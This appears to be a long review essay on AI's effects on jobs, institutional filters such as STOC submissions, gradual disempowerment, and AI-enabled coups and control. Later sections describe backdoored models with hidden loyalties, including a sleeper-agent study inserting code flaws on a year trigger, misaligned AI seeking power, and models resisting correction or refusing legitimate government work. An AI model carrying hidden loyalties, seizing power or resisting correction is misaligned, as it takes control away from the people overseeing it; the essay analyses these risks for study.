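The point about land and energy is stronger. Chips lose value because the same money buys more compute the following year. Albrecht's objection also applies to Restrepo's model, because Restrepo assumes that compute never stops growing.

Even so, inequality could grow enormously without the labour share approaching zero. If total income doubled while the labour share fell from 60 to 30 per cent, total wages would stay the same and capital owners would receive the entire gain. Trammell and Patel favour a global tax on capital, while Albrecht warns that savers would respond by investing less, which would lower wages.

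Zvi Mowshowitz replies in *Dos Capital* that the essay relies on several unlikely assumptions, often unstated. One is that a world run on AI would still support human life. That is easier to accept if people keep control of AI, but the essay also assumes that today's property rights would survive an upheaval larger than the industrial revolution.

### Evidence on jobs and pay in 2025 and 2026

So far, the clearest signs of AI's effect on the labour market concern young people looking for their first jobs. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) use records from ADP, which runs payrolls for American firms. Their main sample covers 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month, in firms that stayed in the data from January 2021 to June 2026. They sort occupations into five groups by how much of the work language models could help with, and compare employment across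 the groups since November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11 per cent in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10 per cent in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations was about 19 per cent lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others. Older workers showed no comparable gap. There was no general loss of jobs, since employment across all ages grew by about 4 per cent in the most exposed group and 6 per cent in the whole sample.

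The first version of the study, in August 2025, reported a 13 per cent decline, and the November 2025 version reported 16 per cent. Both figures were adjusted for changes affecting whole firms, so they cannot be compared with the latest one. Without that adjustment, the gap grew from 15 per cent in July 2025 to 19 per cent in June 2026.

Firms opened this gap by hiring fewer young people, not by dismissing more. Employment fell most in occupations where people mainly use AI to do tasks for them, and held steady or grew where they mainly use it to support their own work. The gap remains when the researchers exclude technology firms, or account for remote work and each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates. It also kept growing after interest rates peaked.

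There are good reasons to doubt that AI caused all of this decline. Exposed occupations employ more graduates, and adjusting for education reduces the estimated difference between the most and least exposed groups from 18 to 9 percentage points. This adjustment may remove part of AI's effect, though, since AI is particularly good at the kind of knowledge that colleges teach. A similar gap also appears in occupations that employ few graduates. Exposed occupations had also boomed during the pandemic, and some of the later fall reversed that boom. But they were back near their pre-pandemic position by late 2022, and then fell well below it.

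A bigger problem is that the pattern is much weaker in national data. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed groups was 13.2 percentage points in the ADP sample but only 2.2 points in the Census Bureau's American Community Survey, which is too small to distinguish from zero. In a summary of the new version, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), Brynjolfsson and colleagues add that the estimates behind the earlier headlines, which allow for firm-wide changes in hiring, now depend more on the choice of method. They describe their findings as early indicators, not proof that AI is the cause.

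Other studies have reached different conclusions:

- Kaymak (2026), in *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI*, a study for the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, finds that unemployment has risen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, especially among the young. People there are taking longer to find new jobs, but are not losing jobs any faster.
- Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, use the government's monthly household survey. They find no significant rise in recent graduates' unemployment in summer 2026, compared with earlier summers, older graduates or young people without degrees. Counting graduates who want a job but are not actively looking for one does not change the result.
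- The Yale Budget Lab found no clear link between AI use and employment in October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).
- The Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US estimate that the American economy has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than if growth had continued at its 2005–19 pace, as Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, report. Higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may explain part of the shortfall.

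These results conflict less than they seem to. Fairlie and Wu study all recent graduates, so they could miss a decline in exposed occupations if graduates found other work. A graduate who wanted to be a programmer but now manages a shop has lost something, but does not count as unemployed. The household survey also includes too few young people to show moderate changes in particular occupations. There is fairly good evidence that hiring of young people in exposed jobs has slowed, but weaker evidence that AI is the main reason.

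The early pattern also differs from the transition in Restrepo's model, where everyone keeps working and wages adjust. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found in payroll data that employment changed while base pay barely did, though their figures leave out bonuses and shares. Employers rarely cut pay, so they may be reducing hiring instead. In that case, automation would first hurt people who don't yet have a job, and the effect would be slow to appear in average wages.

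Enrolment in American computer science programmes fell in autumn 2026, probably partly because students fear that AI will take entry-level programming jobs.

Enrolment reflects what students expect the job market to be like in several years, and they may be wrong. If firms still need experienced programmers in the 2030s, students who avoid programming now will have created a shortage, and those who studied it may earn more. If AI can do that work by then, the students who avoided it will have saved years of training. Either way, firms that hire fewer beginners now will have fewer experienced people to promote later, but a firm that trained more beginners could lose them to competitors that hadn't paid for the training.

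## How institutions change when human effort is no longer scarce

Cheap AI labour affects institutions as well as wages. Many institutions rely on the effort of applying or submitting something to limit how many people do it and to show who is serious. Governments and firms also have practical reasons to treat people well, because they need people's work, taxes, military service or attention. AI can make effort a less effective filter and weaken these reasons, even if it does exactly what its operator asks.

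### Why effort works as a filter

Suppose a tailored cover letter improves an applicant's prospects by $100. A well-suited worker, who quickly sees what the employer wants, can write one in $40 worth of time. A poorly suited worker would need $160 worth of time, so they send a standard letter. Employers can find suitable workers by reading the letters, even if they have no other use for good letters. Economists call this signalling, after a 1973 paper by Michael Spence.

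If AI can write a tailored cover letter for $1, applicants who would not have written one themselves will send one too. They are making a sensible choice and breaking no rules, but the employer can no longer use the letters to tell applicants apart. The employer also receives more letters, because people apply for jobs that were not worth the effort before.

### The STOC conference

Theoretical computer scientists publish much of their best work at conferences, where a committee selects the papers. The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), one of the leading conferences, received about 800 submissions in each of the past two years. It lists 1,665 submissions for 2027.

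That is more than the committee expected. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* (2026) gives a likely range of 1,200 to 1,600 submissions, and perhaps many more without new rules. Submissions to two other theory conferences also rose in a year, by 50 per cent at SODA and 66 per cent at ITCS. Submissions to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, rose from 20,000 to 60,000. AI is probably not the only cause there, since ICLR had already grown from 12,000 the year before.

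STOC's committee has 99 members. If each paper had three readers from the committee, each member would read about 24 papers for 800 submissions and about 50 for 1,665. Outside reviewers do some of this work, but their time is also limited.

Researchers used to need to understand a problem, in most cases, to make progress on it. People who knew the field also knew how high the standards were at STOC, a theoretical computer science conference, so they held back their weaker papers. AI tools now let authors solve important open problems without understanding them or knowing why anyone cares. Such authors are less likely to hold back a mediocre paper. They may also be unable to answer questions about a good one, which matters because the conference exists partly for researchers to learn from each other.

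The committee responded with rules that it describes as experiments. STOC's *Call for Papers* and STOC's *Author Video Instructions* give the details:

- Nobody may be an author of more than five submissions.
- All authors must be human, and reviewers can see their names.
- Submissions are public, which discourages rushed drafts and lets reviewers use AI without breaching confidentiality.
- An author must record a talk of 20 to 30 minutes explaining the work. A paper without a video counts as withdrawn, and reviewers may reject a paper for a poor talk alone.
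- Authors and reviewers may use AI, but authors must disclose any substantial use.

These rules rely on a person's time, reputation and understanding, which are still scarce. The limit of five does little about growth that comes from new authors, since 1,665 people could each submit one paper. The video tests understanding more directly, but an author could rehearse an AI-written script. Answers to live questions would be harder to fake, but asking them would use up the committee's time. Naming authors may also make reviewers kinder to famous ones. The committee will announce its decisions in February 2027, so there is no evidence yet on how well the rules work.

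AI can also help the people who do the filtering. For the 2026 conference, STOC's *Experimental Program* offered authors feedback from a tool based on Google's Gemini model, partly to catch mistakes before submission. If AI can check proofs as easily as it writes them, reviewers will have less to do for each paper, though they will still have to decide which correct results deserve attention. Some of the extra papers also benefit the field because they solve problems that people wanted solved.

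Another response is to stop rewarding volume. In *The New Hiring/Job Search Meta*, the mathematician Sophie Huiberts describes a common European practice in which job applicants submit three papers of their choice, and points out that any further papers then add almost nothing to an application. This protects hiring committees from a flood of papers, but it doesn't establish who did the thinking in the three submitted.

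### Cover letters on Freelancer.com

Two studies have examined a labour market where application letters became much less useful for identifying good workers. On the website Freelancer.com, employers post short jobs, and workers from around the world bid for them with a price and a brief letter. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, used a language model to score how well each letter for a coding job fitted the job description. Before such models became common, a letter that scored one standard deviation higher improved a worker's chances as much as lowering the bid by $26, a large difference when bids range from $30 to $250. Higher-scoring letters also predicted that the worker would complete the job successfully. Once language models were in wide use, employers valued tailored letters much less, and the letters no longer predicted success.

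In April 2023 a website where workers bid for jobs gave some of its paying members a button that writes their cover letters for them. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) analysed 5.8 million bids from before and after the change. The correlation between a tailored letter and a reply from the employer fell by 52 per cent. It also fell for letters written without the tool, since employers could not see who had used it. Employers paid more attention to workers' records on the site instead, and the correlation between reputation and replies rose by 22 per cent. The button may not explain the whole change, because OpenAI had released GPT-4 a month earlier, but in either case the cause would be that AI had made letters easier to write.

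To estimate who loses, Galdin and Silbert built a model of the market before AI and then removed the letters:

| | Change without letters |
|---|---|
| Hiring of the most able fifth of workers | −19% |
| Hiring of the least able fifth | +14% |
| Average wages | −5% |
| Total benefit to workers and employers | −1% |

The total hardly changes because employers pay less for the less able workers they hire, and workers save the time they used to spend writing. But able workers lose a way to prove their ability and often cannot afford to compete on price.

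These results are simulated. In the real market, Cui and colleagues found no change in overall hiring or wages in the first five months. The findings are compatible because real letters lost only part of their value and employers could turn to reputation. However, Galdin and Silbert estimate that workers' visible characteristics, including reputation, explain only about 3 per cent of the differences in ability. Employers who rely on reputation may choose badly, and newcomers have no reputation to show. Young people could then find it harder to get a first job, both because firms may hire fewer beginners and because they may struggle to recognise the good ones.

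Employers might use AI interviews to replace the lost filter. Chicago Booth Review's *AI Job Interviews Lead to Better Outcomes* (2026) suggests that AI interviewers may pick better applicants because they stay consistent across many conversations. An interview tests applicants more directly than a letter does, at least until they can get hidden AI help there too.

Courts, agencies that consult the public, and any other office that has to answer whatever it receives could face the same problem. They could charge a fee, but this would favour the rich. Checking identities would stop one person from posing as thousands, but would expose people who have reason to stay anonymous. A new filter may control the volume but exclude people the old one would have let through.

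### Why institutions serve people

Institutions depend on human effort in a more basic way too. A government needs people who earn taxable incomes, and soldiers who follow its orders. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue that this dependence is a large part of why institutions serve people, and that AI could remove it. *Gradual disempowerment* is the loss of human influence over the economy, the state and culture through many small replacements of people by AI. The argument has six premises:

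1. Economies, states and cultures broadly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees that they always will.
2. People keep them that way through explicit control, such as voting and choosing what to buy, and through implicit control, which comes from the institutions' need for human work and thought.
3. If institutions need people less, both kinds of control weaken, and the results can drift away from what people want.
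4. Where institutions already reward harmful results, AI systems may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. A loss of influence in one system can cause losses in the others.
6. If the losses go far enough, people can no longer command resources or affect outcomes, and may even be unable to secure their own survival.

Implicit control is easy to overlook because nobody has ever lived without it. Suppose a government orders the police to fire on a crowd. Voters may punish the government at the next election, which is explicit control. Officers may also refuse the order, and workers across the country may go on strike, which is implicit control. A government with automated police and an automated economy would not have to worry about refusals or strikes.

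People do most of the work in the economy and decide what it is for. American consumer spending is about 70 per cent of GDP, and wages are about 60 per cent. Workers can strike, or refuse to join an industry they think harmful, but this puts less pressure on employers who can use AI instead. If wages fall as a share of GDP, spending by people who live on them also determines less of what the economy produces. In the milder outcome that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people live comfortably but have less and less say. In the worst, they cannot afford land, energy or food because AI-run businesses can outbid them.

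In discussing the state, Kulveit and colleagues draw on the historian Charles Tilly, who linked the growth of more responsive government to rulers' need for taxes and soldiers. They also cite South Korea and Taiwan, where autocratic governments invested in education and the rule of law, and democracy followed about two generations later. But the political scientist Agustina Paglayan has found that governments often expanded primary schooling after violent unrest, to teach obedience. That still fits the idea that rulers invest in people they depend on or fear, though these rulers were hardly trying to give people more influence.

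The argument about culture is more speculative. Ideas have always needed people to spread them, so an ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear along with their communities. AI systems can now also write, recommend and pass on ideas, so a harmful idea might survive without a healthy community to support it. Kulveit and colleagues give the early example of "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and these texts entered the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting could then make other companies' models behave the same way. But the harm was small, and developers now usually adjust their models to prevent such behaviour. So far, the case suggests, if anything, that operators can correct this kind of drift.

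### How one loss can lead to another

People might hope that a healthy institution would correct a failing one. Kulveit and colleagues think this can simply move the problem, as in the case of a government that replaces lost wages:

1. AI takes over most work, and people lose their earnings.
2. The government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income.
3. Living standards recover, but the government no longer needs its citizens' earnings, while they depend on its payments.
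4. If a later government cuts the payments or restricts protest, citizens have no taxes or labour to withhold.

The companies that pay for all this would also gain influence over the government. Kulveit and colleagues point to the tobacco industry, which used its money for decades to shape both laws and public attitudes. But many governments eventually taxed and restricted smoking heavily, against the industry's wishes. Links between institutions can therefore correct a harm as well as spread it, although here the correction came after millions of deaths.

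80,000 Hours' *Gradual disempowerment* describes how people could lose control even if their AI systems follow their directions. In its scenario, the first leaders to adopt AI do well, so their competitors copy them. Later, a company's board overrules its AI's advice and the share price collapses, because the AI had the better strategy. Officials find that they no longer understand the systems behind public services well enough to change them. They could still switch everything off, but doing so would be very damaging. 80,000 Hours is very uncertain about how likely such scenarios are.

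### The intelligence curse and resource-rich states

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine make a similar argument about incentives, which they call the "intelligence curse". They think governments and large companies invest in ordinary people because people bring in money through taxes or profits, and because they can threaten a leader's hold on power through votes or revolt. AGI would weaken the first reason because governments and companies could earn money from machines instead. Drago and Laine therefore compare AGI to oil, which also takes a lot of capital to exploit and provides income to whoever controls it.

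Political scientists call a country that lives on such income a rentier state. Many of these countries are poorer and less free than they might have been, a pattern known as the resource curse. The Democratic Republic of the Congo has some of the richest mineral deposits in the world, but 73.5 per cent of its people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024. Saudi Arabia, which gets about three-quarters of its revenue from oil, has loosened restrictions on women while beginning to diversify its economy. The theory predicts this when a government starts to need more of its people's work.

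Norway is the obvious counterexample. Its oil fund was worth over $1.7 trillion in 2025, or more than $300,000 per person, and the country is still a stable democracy with one of the highest standards of living in the world. Drago and Laine suggest that we will know the intelligence curse is taking hold when governments' sources of revenue look like those of resource states. But by their own figures, Norway gets about 30 per cent of its revenue from oil, and the Congo about a third from mining. Countries with similar shares can have opposite outcomes, so the share alone is a poor warning sign.

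Norway was already a democracy with little corruption, working courts and an independent press when it found oil. A 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti suggests this mattered. Most countries they examined became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. The Congo had a long history of war and misrule, so it is hard to know how much of its poverty to blame on minerals.

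Oman and Equatorial Guinea are a closer comparison. Both had been poor, each had been ruled by a single autocrat since the 1970s, and both earned slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, deaths of young children fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while in Equatorial Guinea they fell only from 263 to 109. Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who made the comparison, argue that oil-rich rulers build welfare states when they face a credible threat of revolt, and Oman's ruler had faced a serious rebellion.

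These cases suggest that people can do well under a government that barely needs their taxes, provided they can vote it out or threaten it with revolt. Drago and Laine reply that AI surveillance and cheap armed drones would make revolt hopeless, leaving democracy as the only protection. They also expect AI to be a worse curse than oil, since oil runs out and oil states still need people as soldiers and officials.

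That difference also limits what we can conclude from the comparison. Norway gets most of its revenue from sources other than oil, and Norwegians still run its ministries, hospitals and army. Its success is evidence that a democracy can handle a windfall, but not that democracy would survive if the state didn't need its people. The failures are equally inconclusive, because no resource state has ever replaced its workforce.

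### Would votes be enough?

Voters could keep the law on their side even if nobody needed their work. Pensioners do little paid work and no military service, yet politicians in most democracies try hard to please them. This is a reason to doubt that people lose explicit control when institutions stop depending on them. AI could even strengthen that control by helping voters understand a complicated law or notice when an official is misleading them. Kulveit and colleagues themselves propose developing AI delegates that would argue for people's interests.

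They would reply that pensioners live in a state that still depends on their working children, so their influence does not show how much power votes alone provide. A ministry will also have AI advice, probably with more compute and better access to the records. Even with excellent advisers, millions of voters will still have to agree on what they want and act together.

The objection is strongest if every AI obeys its operator, because voters can then trust their AI advisers, as long as the voter, not the company providing the service, is the operator. In that case, the objection largely succeeds in countries where elections already decide who commands the state's AI, and Norway's experience supports it. It fails where people have no such power. Even in a democracy, a few people could seize power more easily, because a leader who ignored an election result would no longer have to fear that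 soldiers and officials might refuse to cooperate.

### Would owners keep control?

One could also object to the last premise, that people as a whole would become powerless, because human owners would still decide what AI is used for. If every system obeys its operator, and the operators work for the owners, then everything the machines produce serves some person's purpose.

Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's argument that ownership does not protect people's power when the economy changes quickly. His example is England's landed aristocrats, who were rich and powerful when the industrial revolution began but still lost influence to entrepreneurs. However, the entrepreneurs were also people who owned capital, so the example supports the idea that today's owners could lose power to new owners, but not that they could lose it to machines.

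If AI is obedient, the objection therefore succeeds against the most extreme version of the argument, in which the economy serves no human purpose. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that some AI systems may in effect own themselves, but that would mean their operators had lost control. Less extreme versions of the argument are still serious. Most people own little capital, so a small minority of humans could control the economy. Competition could also push owners to spend most of their growing wealth on more compute, much as it pushed the two banks to automate.

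Some people may not mind having little influence if they live well. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that a happy society run by benevolent AI could look like a utopia. This is a reason to doubt that disempowerment would be a catastrophe, but not to doubt that it will happen. However, if AI obeys its operators, people without influence would depend on the operators' benevolence and have no remedy if the operators changed their minds.

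### Is the mechanism specified well enough?

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), by the philosopher Petr Jedlička, is the most detailed academic critique. Jedlička objects that Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes matters worse. Their account has little room for people who notice what is happening, organise and fight back. This challenges the premise that losses in one system spread to the others, and the conclusion that the result would be global and permanent.

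Workers have often resisted technology that threatened their livelihoods. English textile workers, the Luddites, smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. People who lose work to AI will often be skilled professionals, who may be better at organising. Jedlička expects society to split between those whose livelihoods depend on the AI industry and those who have lost out to it. Resistance may depend more on whom the public blames for a particular layoff than on whether AI caused it.

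Countries are also likely to diverge. The European Union has strong traditions of workers' rights and social insurance, China's government tightly controls its companies, and the United States regulates AI more lightly. AI will reach them at different speeds and under different rules, so its political effects may differ between them.

Kulveit and colleagues can answer that countries which hold back will fall behind, which is the competitive pressure Dafoe describes. They expect AI-equipped security forces to make protest less effective, but accept that determined international action could still prevent the outcome. Jedlička concedes that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived. Conflict could also produce a violent crisis instead of a correction.

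*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) attempts to specify the mechanism more exactly with a simulation. In the model, governments keep spending on visible crises and neglect long-term work, their experts leave, and officials eventually lack the skill to question AI recommendations. People still vote, but their votes have little effect. This takes 15 to 20 years without countermeasures and 25 to 35 with the usual ones. These figures come from the model's assumptions rather than measurements of any real government, so they are very weak evidence about timing.

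Jedlička's critique applies equally whether or not AI obeys its operators. It succeeds against the claim that disempowerment would be uniform and permanent, because Kulveit and colleagues have not shown that resistance must fail. It is much weaker against the premise that people lose influence as institutions stop needing them, because many forms of resistance depend on institutions needing people. Hollywood's screenwriters, for example, won limits on the use of AI in their work after striking for almost five months in 2023. They had leverage because the studios could not yet make films and series without them.

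## How obedient AI could concentrate power

Strikes and refused orders have defeated many attempts to seize power. Better control of AI could weaken this protection, because a system that reliably does what its operator intends will do the same for a would-be dictator. A seizure of power using such AI would be faster and more deliberate than gradual disempowerment.

### How refusal defeated the Kapp Putsch

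On 13 March 1920, a naval brigade of about 5,000 men occupied Berlin's government quarter, and Wolfgang Kapp, a nationalist official, declared himself chancellor of Germany. Most army commanders declined to defend the elected government, which fled the city. Kapp still gave up after four days because too few people would work for him. Many senior officials ignored his orders. The central bank would not pay out money without an authorised signature. Millions of workers joined a general strike, which left Berlin without trams, gas or electricity.

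A modern Kapp might be able to replace these people with AI, one group at a time:

1. AI systems draft decrees and run the ministries, so it no longer matters if officials stay at home.
2. AI systems approve payments, so no bank clerk can hold back the money.
3. Automated trains and power stations keep the city running through a strike.
4. Armed drones patrol the streets, and the leader no longer needs even the 5,000 men.

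Each step leaves fewer people whose refusal matters. Suppose a crackdown needs the obedience of ten groups, and a refusal by any one of them is enough to stop it. If each group has a 20 per cent chance of refusing, independently of the others, the leader's chances rise as machines replace people:

| Groups still made up of people | Chance that every group obeys |
|---|---|
| 10 | 11% |
| 5 | 33% |
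| 2 | 64% |
| 0 | 100% |

Real groups watch each other when deciding whether to obey. The political scientist Naunihal Singh, who studied coups in Ghana, found that soldiers tend to join whichever side they expect to win. An early refusal can therefore lead other groups to refuse, so a leader who first replaces the most independent-minded groups with AI may gain more than the table suggests.

Kapp was an outsider, and an obedient AI payment system that answered only to the elected government would have rejected his orders as firmly as the bank did. Better control of AI protects against outsiders as long as they cannot steal or fake the operator's authority. The danger comes mainly from people who are already operators, such as a president who loses an election and decides to stay in office.

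The weak links that slow economic growth in Jones and Tonetti's model also offer some protection against concentrated power. As long as an essential job still needs people, those people can refuse to do it. But it takes far fewer jobs to keep a ruler in power than to grow an economy, so this protection could disappear well before AI can do all work.

### Three routes to an AI-enabled coup

In their 2025 report *AI-Enabled Coups*, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe three routes to a coup, which a plotter could combine. Davidson discusses the report in *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), an interview for AXRP, a podcast on AI safety research.

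A leader, such as a head of state, a general or the chief executive of an AI company, could fill an institution with AI systems loyal to that leader alone. Human officials usually owe their loyalty to the law or the constitution, and have colleagues, families and reputations to think of. AI systems that replace them might follow whoever is in charge. The replacements need not be secret at first, because each can have an ordinary justification, such as saving money.

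Someone with access to a model's training could give it a hidden loyalty. The model would serve its official operators well for years, then act for someone else at a decisive moment. The operators would have lost control to whoever planted the loyalty, without knowing it. In 2024, Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic demonstrated something similar on a small scale. They trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024, and standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. If AI systems build their own successors, a hidden loyalty might also pass from one generation of models to the next.

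The remaining route is exclusive access. A few people might control models far more capable than anyone else's and use many copies of them to plan strategy, break into computer systems or design weapons. This work would once have required thousands of specialists, some of whom would have objected or warned the public. The software feedback loop that MacAskill and Moorhouse describe could make this route easier by turning a small technical lead into a large one.

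Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar suggest safeguards against each route, including rules that forbid AI systems from assisting in coups, audits for hidden loyalties, and wider sharing of the most capable models. Their analysis is a forecast, and no government has yet fallen to an AI-enabled coup. It also assumes that armies and ministries will trust AI with work they have good reasons to hand over slowly. However, AI wouldn't have to be cheaper or better than people at every task, because a leader who fears disobedience may accept less capable soldiers if they never refuse orders.

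### Trading misalignment for misuse

Making AI less obedient is not a simple solution, because a system that ignores its operators can also be dangerous. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) describe this as a possible dilemma in *Misalignment or misuse?*. They define AGI as AI that is much better than people at every kind of intellectual work, a higher bar than usual. They count it as aligned if it tries to do what its designers or users want.

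- If AGI is misaligned, it may take power from humanity, because power is useful for almost any goal.
- If AGI is aligned, the people who command it may use it to take power from everyone else.

To misuse AI deliberately, people need systems that are aligned enough to follow their plans. Progress on alignment can therefore worsen the problem of misuse.

Some philosophers doubt that misaligned AI would seek power. Nathaniel Sharadin argues that extreme power need not serve an AI system's goals better than moderate power, and that trying to disempower humanity would have downsides as well as benefits. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reply that the downsides would be small for a system vastly more capable than people. They also expect developers to build AI with open-ended goals, for which more power is nearly always useful. They present this as a credible argument that still needs extensive evidence.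 If Sharadin is right, there is less reason to insist on strict obedience and accept the risks that come with it.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think many current techniques for aligning AI plausibly increase the risk of misuse, but that some ways of aligning it could in principle leave that risk unchanged. They therefore do not think developers must choose between risking a catastrophe from misaligned AI and risking one from misuse. The two researchers conclude that good governance is essential, alongside technical methods such as making models harder to manipulate.

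The dangers of human power grabs and misaligned AI can also reinforce each other. A leader who seizes power with AI must trust it with weapons and administration, and gets rid of many of the people who might notice if it misbehaved. If the AI systems were misaligned, they would be well placed to take power themselves.

### Should AI obey every lawful order?

A developer could design AI to follow any lawful instruction from its operator, or to refuse to help anyone gain power illegitimately. Anthropic has chosen a version of the second approach. In *Claude's Constitution*, the document Anthropic uses to shape its models' behaviour, Askell and Carlsmith ask Claude to think of itself as one of the "many hands" that illegitimate power grabs have historically needed. They say Claude should refuse to take part, even if Anthropic asks it to, just as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters.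 *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, a legal commentary, points out that the constitution encourages such refusal rather than merely permitting it.

Claude must never help with the most flagrant attempts to seize power. In less obvious cases, it has to judge whether someone is gaining power by a fair process, remains accountable to others such as courts and voters, and acts openly. It should also treat any argument for giving one party outsized power as a warning that someone may be manipulating Claude.

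Refusing to take part is different from resisting control. Claude may decline a task and say why, but it should not lie, sabotage work or try to escape in order to stop Anthropic from correcting it or switching it off. Askell and Carlsmith justify this by comparing four cases:

| | The model has good values | The model has bad values |
|---|---|---|
| It accepts correction | Little is lost | People can prevent a disaster |
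| It resists correction | People may avoid a disaster, but only by luck | The result could be catastrophic |

This comparison doesn't account for the values of the people who do the correcting. If they want to seize power, they can try to retrain the model until it stops refusing. Askell and Carlsmith address part of this problem. They say that if thieves steal the model, or a group inside Anthropic bypasses the company's official procedures, Claude should no longer support their efforts to control it. There is much less protection if the official procedures go wrong, because Claude could decline to help but should not sabotage its own retraining.

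The main drawback of this design is that a model has to judge what is legitimate. As Askell and Carlsmith acknowledge, Claude often has little information about the wider situation, cannot always check what people tell it, and may be deliberately deceived. They give the indefinite postponement of a required election as an example of illegitimate power. In 1940, Britain's Parliament postponed a general election because of the war, and it kept extending the delay until 1945. A model helping to draft the first postponement law could not have predicted when the delays would end, and refusing to help would have obstructed a democracy fighting for survival.

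Copies of the same model also tend to make the same decision. Suppose one model did the work of all ten groups in the earlier example and had the same 20 per cent chance of refusing as each human group. The crackdown would then go ahead 80 per cent of the time, compared with 11 per cent when ten human groups decided separately. The model would have to refuse 89 per cent of the time to give as much protection as those groups. A mistaken refusal could also stop a legitimate government's work everywhere at once.

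Anthropic wrote the constitution for its general-access models and has some specialised models that do not fully fit it. If models for armies and police fell outside such rules, they would lack the refusals to help someone seize power, and theirs is the obedience a plotter would most need. Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* that it is too early to make the document hard to amend, because Anthropic still has so much to learn. Keeping it easy to amend helps Anthropic correct mistakes, but also makes it a weak constraint on Anthropic. An essay in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, objects that Anthropic's document, unlike a political constitution, does not set out to protect the ruled by limiting the ruler's power.

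Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, published on 14 September 2026, puts more emphasis on human control. Revell (2026), in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*, reports that the 37-page code is meant to guide the development of Microsoft's own models from 2027. THE Journal, a technology magazine, reported that the code ranks human control above a model's capability, autonomy and task completion. Models must accept shutdown, and must fail at a task rather than work around the rules. Woollacott (2026), in *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development*, reports that the draft also bans certain actions outright.

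Both companies want people to be able to stop their models, but Microsoft's priorities are easier to test. An auditor can check whether a model shut down when told to, but can check whether it judged legitimacy well only if people agree on what is legitimate. A model that puts human control first also has less opportunity to impose its own political judgement, or its developer's.

A rule that humans must control AI does not settle which humans should control it. An AI controlled by a president who defies the courts is still under human control. A model that obeys every lawful order protects against abuses of power only as long as the law does, and people who seize power often change the law. Askell and Carlsmith anticipate this, and want Claude to support checks on power even where the law does not require them. But that gives an unelected private company's idea of legitimacy some influence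 over what governments can do, which is hard to justify when the government is democratic.

### Who controls the controllers?

The US government and Anthropic are already fighting over that influence in court. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes how the dispute began. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, told officials that AI contracts must let the military put the systems to "any lawful use". Anthropic's terms prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. On 24 February, Hegseth gave the company three days to accept the new terms, and it refused. He formally declared Claude a supply-chain risk on 3 March, and the Pentagon then ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days.

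A federal appeals court voted two to one on 25 September to uphold the decision. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes Anthropic's argument that the ruling gives the Pentagon's head "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motives. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely, because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

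The Pentagon has a serious argument. An elected government answers to voters, Congress and the courts, and a supplier that can restrict an army's tools in wartime is a real weakness. To a general, a model that might refuse orders because of its developer's rules looks much like a model with a hidden loyalty. The main difference is that Anthropic publishes its rules, so the general can read them before buying and choose another supplier.

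Anthropic's side of the argument is also strong. Autonomous weapons and automated surveillance would replace soldiers and officials who might otherwise refuse an illegal order. A company that declines to supply them is using the same power to refuse. If the government can exclude it from defence work for doing so, other companies will be more reluctant to refuse. The dispute was about limits in a contract rather than refusals by Claude itself, but a government could drop a supplier for either reason.

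Someone also has to control Anthropic. Askell and Carlsmith give the company's official decision-making processes the final say when people disagree about overseeing Claude, so it matters who runs those processes. When Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public on 26 October 2026, its documents described two centres of power, as Fortune reported that month:

- The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees may not directly own shares in the company, elects most of the board.
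- A company belonging to the seven co-founders holds a single share with 50.1 per cent of the vote on almost everything else.

All other shareholders have 49.9 per cent of that vote, so they cannot outvote the founders. Each founder has pledged to give away 80 per cent of their stake, and can do so without weakening the founders' control. Their control ends only if fewer than three founders remain in the holding company for 90 days. The trust's power has no end date, but it can be amended.

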